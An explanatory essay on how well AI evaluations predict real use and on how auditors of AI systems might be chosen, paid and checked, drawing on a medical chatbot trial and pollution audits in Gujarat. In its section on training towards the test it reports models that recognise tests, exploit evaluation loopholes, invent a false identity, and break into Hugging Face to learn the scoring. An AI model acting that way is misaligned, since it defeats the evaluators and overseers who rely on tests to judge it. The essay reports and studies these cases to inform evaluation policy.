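*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial that provides the best evidence on the gap between AI's performance in tests and in real use. (Andrew Bean also led the review of benchmarks.) Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a sudden severe headache, and revised them until they agreed on what the patient should do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that might explain each scenario.

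The trial had 1,298 participants, all adults in the UK. Some used one of three language models, GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, to work out what was wrong and what to do. The rest used whatever they would normally use at home, which was mostly a search engine. The models knew the medicine, but much of it got lost on the way to the participant:

| Who had to name a relevant condition | How often they did |
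| --- | --- |
| The model alone, reading the full scenario | 94.9% |
| The model, in conversation with a participant | 66–73% |
| The participant, after the conversation | Under 34.5% |

The people without a language model were more likely to name a relevant condition, with about 1.8 times the odds of those who had one. The groups did not differ significantly in choosing what to do next, and most people in every group chose wrongly.

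Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations to find out why. In 16 of them, the participant's first message left out important information. The models also made mistakes. When two participants described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. Across all the conversations, the models suggested about two conditions each time. Only a third of these suggestions were correct, and participants were poor at picking the right one.

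The usual tests did not predict this. In several cases, a model scored over 80 per cent on medical exam questions about a condition, while fewer than 20 per cent of the participants using the model got the scenario right. Bean and colleagues then replaced the participants with a language model that played the patient. The simulated patients were much better than the real people at naming conditions, and their results did not predict which scenarios real people would find difficult.

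The participants were not ill, and a frightened patient might behave differently. The bigger limitation is that the trial ran from August to October 2024, and the models of late 2026 are far more capable. A newer model may be much better at asking for the missing symptom, so it would be a mistake to apply the 34.5 per cent to a chatbot that a hospital might buy today. The trial does show that a model can pass the exam and the simulation and still fail to help people.

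There may be cheaper ways to bring tests closer to real use. The *2026 June "AI Evaluation" Digest* (2026), a newsletter, reports that OpenAI replayed real conversations, had a model write the next reply, and found the results a good guide to fuller simulations of how people would use the model. This method should catch bad replies to the muddled messages real patients send, but it cannot show whether a patient then understands the reply and calls an ambulance.

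### When the experts disagree

Experts may be no more consistent than the tests, as Binet and Simon would have pointed out, so the evidence above does not by itself show that experts should keep the decision. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked experienced AI safety researchers to score research proposals written by a language model. Four researchers scored each set of proposals independently, discussed their disagreements in pairs, and then revised their scores.

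Before the discussion, researchers agreed on which of two proposals was better only 53 per cent of the time, compared with about 50 per cent for tossing a coin. After the discussion, agreement rose to 68 per cent among judgements the researcher felt strongly confident about. Baig and colleagues then kept only pairs with a clear gap between the scores, which left a test of 92 pairs with an estimated agreement of 77 per cent.

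The 77 per cent is therefore the agreement on fairly easy cases, because it excludes the close calls. It is also a cautious estimate, since it often combines scores from different people. On the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals, agreement was 83 per cent. A reader of *TASTE* on the forum LessWrong objected that the judges had too few resources to form a considered opinion, which may well explain some of the disagreement. Some researchers had also misread a proposal the first time.

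The best language model agreed with the researchers' labels 60 per cent of the time. With only 92 pairs, the margin of error is about ten points, so this is barely distinguishable from guessing. A developer could not rely on that model to choose safety research, but a single researcher's judgement would not be reliable enough either. The discussions seem to have helped, and it takes little effort to have two or more people judge separately and then confer.

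Some decisions regulators care about, such as whether a developer's argument about catastrophic risk is sound, are more like judging a research proposal than counting objects. If experts barely agree on the answers, a test scored against their answers will be unreliable too.

### Training towards the test

Binet and Simon feared that parents might coach their children for the test, but coaching one child would have spoiled only one result. A developer can train a model on thousands of tasks that resemble a test, and every customer then uses that model.

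Training a model on the skills a test measures is often legitimate. If training on medical conversations makes a model better at them, its score should rise. The score becomes misleading when it rises faster than the ability, perhaps because the model has seen the questions or learned the test's format.

The usual defence is to hide the questions. Kelly and colleagues published 112 of their 544 questions and kept the rest private. But outsiders cannot check hidden questions for mistakes like the wrong file name in the joint government exercise, so they have to trust the people who wrote them. Another defence is to write new tests after training. When OpenAI revised the system card for GPT-6 Astra, it added information on which of its alignment tests it had built after training.

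Tests of behaviour can miss problems, since nobody can list all the ways a model might misbehave. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* describes AI agents that reduced other models' test scores for ten kinds of failure. Anthropic called such tests "only proxies for real-world misalignment" and had not checked whether the improvement would last through extensive further training on other tasks.

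A model may also behave differently because it recognises a test. In the joint exercise, Seah and colleagues counted at least seven English-language runs in which an agent seemed to realise that its surroundings were simulated. One agent invented a false identity for a US Social Security application and described the task as an exercise. It might have refused if it had believed the application was real, so recognising a test can make a model look worse as well as better. The main difficulty is that the testers could not tell which effect it had.

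*Testing can't keep up with rapidly advancing AI systems* quotes the International AI Safety Report 2026, to which more than 100 experts contributed, as saying that it had become more common for models to tell tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations. OpenAI uses the term "verbalized metagaming" for written reasoning in which a model considers how it will be graded. In July 2026, agents in an OpenAI hacking test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and METR found that they seemed to have done so mainly to learn how the scoring worked.

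Testers can make their simulations more realistic and read a model's reasoning for signs that it has noticed the test. Both help, but a model could recognise a test without writing that down. Good behaviour in a test is therefore weaker evidence than a correct answer, because a model that solves an equation has shown that it can, even if it knows it is being tested.

### What a test can settle

Binet's rule was that passing his scale could rule out mental deficiency in a child, but failing it could not prove deficiency. This makes sense, because solving a hard task shows that a child has the ability, while a child who fails may be tired or shy. The same reasoning applies to testing a model for dangerous abilities. A model that breaks into a well-protected test computer has shown that it can, but one that fails may have been run with poor supporting software, so an expert has to judge how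 hard the testers tried to make it succeed.

Reliability works the other way round, because a buyer wants to know that a model will almost never fail. A few failures can be enough to reject it, but successes only put an upper limit on its failure rate. As a rule of thumb, if a model makes no mistakes in *n* typical cases, its true failure rate is probably below 3 divided by *n*. If a hospital tests its chatbot on 3,000 realistic conversations and it never misses an emergency, it could still miss one in every 1,000 conversations, or ten a year if the hospital has 10,000 conversations a year. The calculation holds only if the test conversations resemble those patients will have.

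| Decision | Can a test settle it? |
| --- | --- |
| Reject a chatbot that misses more emergencies than the hospital allows | Yes, on realistic cases with agreed answers |
| Choose between two versions of a model for one narrow task | Usually, with the same setup and enough cases to rule out chance |
| Conclude that a model has a dangerous ability | Yes, if it demonstrates the ability |
| Conclude that a model lacks a dangerous ability | No, since the testers may have missed it |
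| Let patients use a chatbot | No, though a trial with real users would be strong evidence |
| Expect a model to behave as well in use as it did in tests | No |
| Choose between plans for safety research | No, and one expert can't settle it reliably either |

Even where a test can settle the matter, experts have already chosen the cases, decided which answers are right and picked the harness. In the medical trial, three doctors had to agree on the right course of action for each scenario before anyone could score the answers. A hospital that used those scenarios to reject a chatbot would still be relying on the doctors' judgement, though it could apply that judgement consistently to every product it considered.

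## Does it matter who chooses and pays the certifier?

In most industries, companies hire their own examiners. Binet suspected that doctors who ran institutions made their own results look better than they were, but he could not show this from his figures. An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat has since shown that the same qualified examiners report differently when someone other than the company they examine chooses them, pays them and checks their work.

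### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat ordered the factories most likely to pollute to have a yearly audit. Each factory hired and paid an auditor, who visited three times a year, measured pollutants in the waste water and chimney gases, and reported to the factory and the state's pollution board. Each four-person audit team needed members with degrees in environmental engineering, chemical engineering, chemistry and biology. The board recertified the teams every two years and could strike off auditors who filed inaccurate reports.

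Hardly anyone trusted the audit reports. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues say in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013) that they were told a factory could buy one for as little as 10,000 rupees, about $200. A proper audit cost roughly 40,000 rupees at a textile plant, the most common type of factory, so some auditors were presumably not taking all the samples.

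Working with the pollution board, they ran an experiment on 473 plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat. They put 233 plants, chosen at random, under a new system for 2009 and 2010 and left the other 240 under the old one. The new system had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
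- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20 per cent of the auditors' readings, without warning and usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on how well an auditor's readings matched the colleges'. The least accurate quarter of auditors got 35,000 rupees per audit and the most accurate half got 52,500.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also made surprise visits to some of the plants under the old system. There, auditors had reported 93 per cent of plants as within the legal limit for particles in chimney gas. The colleges found 59 per cent of their own readings above it. The auditors' figures clustered just under the limit, where they would attract little attention:

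| | Old system | New system |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Particle readings just under the limit, according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
| Particle readings just under the limit, according to the colleges | 19% | 14% |
| Readings of all pollutants falsely reported as within the limit | About 29% | About 5% |

The new system therefore cut false reports of compliance by about 80 per cent, though auditors still recorded suspiciously many readings just under the limit.

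Six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new system than at plants under the old one (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). Most of the improvement was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. A few extremely dirty plants under the old system account for part of the gap, and capping the highest 1 per cent of readings reduces it to 0.11.

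The share of readings within the limits hardly changed, because the dirtiest plants cut their pollution most and many of them remained above the limit. The board's penalties probably explain this. It threatened closure or cut off the electricity in more than 70 per cent of cases where a plant exceeded a limit tenfold, but in fewer than 10 per cent of cases where a plant exceeded it by less than half. Honest audits changed the factories' behaviour mainly where the regulator was likely to act on them.

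### Why the result is convincing, and what it leaves open

Plants were assigned to the new system at random, so the two groups were similar at the start. They had comparable waste water, fuel and records of past violations, although fewer plants in the new system had one type of air filter. Any later difference between the groups is therefore very likely to come from the new system. The researchers also didn't have to rely on the auditors' word, because the colleges had measured the same pollutants at the same places.

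Nine audit firms in the first year and fifteen in the second worked under both the old and new systems at once. Duflo and colleagues compared each firm with itself and found that its auditors were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit at a plant under the new system than at one under the old. Because the firm's expertise was the same in both places, this difference can't be explained by the new system attracting better auditors.

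The experiment can't show which of the four parts caused the results, because every plant in the new system got all of them. Reported pollution jumped at these plants when the accuracy bonus began, which is some evidence that pay mattered, but something else could have changed that season. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts need each other. If factories still chose their auditors, auditors would benefit from a reputation for leniency despite the re-checks. Without re-checks, auditors could take the higher fee without changing how they audit.

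The study lasted only two years, and the colleges might have started colluding with the auditors over a longer period. About 30 per cent of the plants in each group filed no audit report in the first year, so the new system did not stop plants from avoiding audits altogether. That problem was much worse in New York.

### New York's audits of hiring software

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, covers software that scores or screens people applying for jobs or promotion. An employer that uses such software must have an independent auditor check it for bias every year. The employer must also publish a summary of the audit and notify candidates. The auditor compares how often the software favours people of different sexes and races. If the software passes 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the women's "impact ratio" is 40 divided by 50, or 0.8. American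 officials often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination.

The employer picks the auditor. According to guidance from the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), auditors do not need the department's approval, and the department keeps no list of them. An auditor must not work for the employer or the software's vendor, have helped to develop the software, or have a significant financial interest in either company. The law does not require an employer to do anything about a bad audit result, though other laws still forbid discrimination.

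For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students looked for the required documents from 391 employers. They found audit reports from 18, about 5 per cent, and notices to candidates from 13. Nobody can tell how many of the others broke the law, because the law covers software only if it substantially assists or replaces human judgement, and in practice each employer decides whether its own software does. Two employers could use the same product and only one would need an audit.

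*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) found 44 reports covering 116 audits after a search of more than a year. Only about 2 per cent of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, had one. Most of the audits reported no ratios below 0.8, but they left out many applicants who had not given their race or sex, and including those applicants could often have brought the ratios below 0.8.

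The good results may also reflect which employers published their audits. The fine for a missing audit is at most $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year, and a discrimination case can cost much more, so an employer with a bad result has a reason not to publish it.

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called the city's enforcement of its AI hiring law "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises the findings. The department had examined 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, but the comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible problems in the same audits. The department relied on complaints to find violations, yet 75 per cent of the staff's test calls about hiring software to the city's helpline never reached it. The department had also not consulted the city's technology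 office.

The department agreed to most of the comptroller's recommendations, and WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) told companies to expect more aggressive enforcement from it generally.

The New York figures are clearer evidence of a weakness in letting employers decide whether to have an audit at all. The evidence doesn't prove that auditors bent their results to please employers. Nobody repeated the auditors' calculations on the original data, the way the colleges repeated the readings in Gujarat.

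### The 737 MAX and the PIP implants

Two failures in older industries involved certifiers with plenty of technical knowledge. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had long let some engineers on Boeing's payroll check the company's aircraft on its behalf. In 2018 and 2019, two 737 MAX aircraft crashed, killing 346 people. In both crashes, flight-control software had repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a false reading from a single sensor.

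The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure reported in 2020 that some of these engineers had known of safety concerns and had not told the FAA. In a 2016 Boeing survey that the committee obtained, 39 per cent of respondents perceived undue pressure. But an international panel of aviation authorities found in 2019 that the FAA knew too little about the software to assess Boeing's work independently, which better incentives for Boeing's engineers would not have fixed. Congress has since required the FAA to approve the individual engineers who act on its behalf.

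The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone. The German firm TÜV Rheinland, PIP's notified body, had certified the company's quality system. According to a 2017 judgment of the EU's Court of Justice, TÜV visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008, always by appointment, and never inspected its business records or had the implants tested. French inspectors discovered the silicone in 2010.

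PIP had chosen and paid TÜV, but had also deceived it. A randomly assigned certifier that made the same announced visits would probably have missed the silicone too. EU law now requires notified bodies to visit makers of such devices unannounced at least once every five years, which is closer to the colleges' re-checks than to random assignment.

### The case for letting developers choose

AI developers could reasonably reply that a frontier model is harder to audit than a chimney, and that an outsider needs help from the engineers who know the model best. A developer may be more open with an evaluator it chose and trusts. If the state appoints one the company doesn't know, the company's lawyers might hand over only what the law requires.

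New York's experience shows how much an auditor's access to the software matters. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the city's rules do not settle how the auditor gets that access or what evidence to collect. Most employers lease the software, so neither they nor their auditors can usually see the vendor's code and training data. An auditor assigned by the city would have had the same problem.

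The state may also choose badly. A department that found one problem where the comptroller found 17 would have had trouble telling a good auditor from a poor one. Good auditors are scarce, and Brundage and colleagues note that many experts on frontier AI own shares in the companies that build it. If only four organisations could do an audit and conflicts of interest ruled out two, random assignment would only be choosing between the remaining two. Changing auditors often would also waste what each had learned. Duflo and colleagues accept this and suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year where a client takes time to understand.

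A well-known evaluator also has a reason to be honest no matter who pays it, because it has a reputation to protect. Concern for reputation probably helps, but it did not stop credit-rating agencies from giving top ratings to risky mortgage securities before the 2008 financial crisis. The banks that issued the securities chose and paid the agencies.

These are good arguments for using skilled auditors and making developers cooperate with them. They are weaker arguments for letting the developer choose the auditor, because a law can also require access for an assigned one. Access also doesn't guarantee sound certification, since Boeing's engineers had full access.

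### Licensing the auditors

The most detailed alternative comes from Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*. These organisations are the licensed private verifiers that some legislators want, and several American measures would create or use them, or something close to them:

| Measure | Who decides that an auditor qualifies | How often developers need an audit |
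| --- | --- | --- |
| California SB 813, passed September 2026 | A state agency | Never, unless they want one |
| Connecticut HB 5222, passed May 2026 | The state, which can pick up to five for a pilot | Never, unless they want one |
| Illinois SB 315, passed in 2026 | No public body; the act sets criteria | Every year from 2028 |
| Great American AI Act, a federal draft | The federal testing centre, CAISI | Twice a year |
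| FRONTIER AI Act, before Congress | The Department of Commerce | Twice a year |

These measures mainly govern who may act as an auditor. Kalkar and colleagues do not describe any of them as assigning auditors to developers or paying auditors from a common fund. Licensing keeps out people who can't do the work, but licensed auditors may still want to please the client. Gujarat had certified its auditors too, and nearly a third of their readings were still false under the old system.

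Brundage and colleagues would manage this conflict with public registers of interests, limits on the other services auditors sell to companies they audit, and a waiting period before staff move between auditor and developer. These rules are easier to introduce than a new way of paying for audits. But an auditor with no shares in a developer and no plans to work there can still want its contract renewed.

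### A common fund

Kalkar and colleagues would stop developers from hiring their own auditors. Developers would pay compulsory fees, on a sliding scale, into a fund that neither they nor the auditors controlled. Licensed auditors would bid for each job with a written plan, and a committee would choose among them, considering competence before price. The developer could object that an auditor had a conflict of interest or lacked the skills, but it could not pick a replacement. The fund would pay the auditor for each agreed stage of the work once it was complete, whatever the findings.

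This plan resembles the Gujarat system but selects auditors by competition instead of by lottery, which is sensible when they differ so much in skill. Kalkar and her co-authors work for organisations that are active in AI evaluation and could benefit from guaranteed funding.

They cite the fees that American public companies pay to the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board as a precedent. Those fees pay for supervising the auditors, but the companies still hire and pay the auditors themselves. In 2013 Duflo and colleagues knew of no market in which the audited party did not directly hire its auditor. A compulsory fund for AI audits would therefore go further than the financial-audit model it is based on.

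Re-checking would also be harder than in Gujarat. The plan sets aside money for repeat evaluations, which neither the companies nor the original auditor could veto, and an oversight body would review a random sample of audits. But if five developers each had two audits a year, repeating 20 per cent of them would give only two re-checks across the industry, too few to rank the auditors by accuracy as the researchers did in Gujarat. The oversight body could instead repeat some tests from every audit, or slip in cases with known answers. Kalkar and colleagues suggest the latter for testing individual evaluators, as forensic laboratories do.

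### Liability and publication

Auditors might be penalised for careless work. Kalkar and colleagues would make them redo unsupported work at their own expense and would suspend or remove those who repeatedly failed. The draft Great American AI Act would instead protect auditors from lawsuits except for wilful misconduct, so an auditor that negligently missed a serious danger could not be sued for it.

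There is a reasonable argument for giving evaluators some protection from liability, because one claim after a disaster could bankrupt a small evaluator, and few would enter the field if they faced that risk. But complete immunity for negligence would remove a useful incentive to be careful, especially if the developer also chooses the evaluator. A cap on damages, with compulsory insurance, would probably be a better compromise.

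The right to publish also affects incentives, because an auditor has less reason to write a critical report if the client can suppress it. Anthropic and OpenAI agreed in 2026 to let outside assessors work inside their companies, but on terms the companies negotiated. Under Kalkar and colleagues' plan, the oversight body would receive every report in full, including the confidential parts, and the public would get a short statement of the result and its limits. In Illinois, officials will receive only the redacted copy.

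The plan would also let auditors report that they had too little evidence to reach a conclusion, and it would require the public statement to give the audit's limitations. A developer then couldn't pass by withholding its test results. New York has no equivalent for employers that publish nothing, because a missing audit there may mean only that the employer has decided the law doesn't apply.
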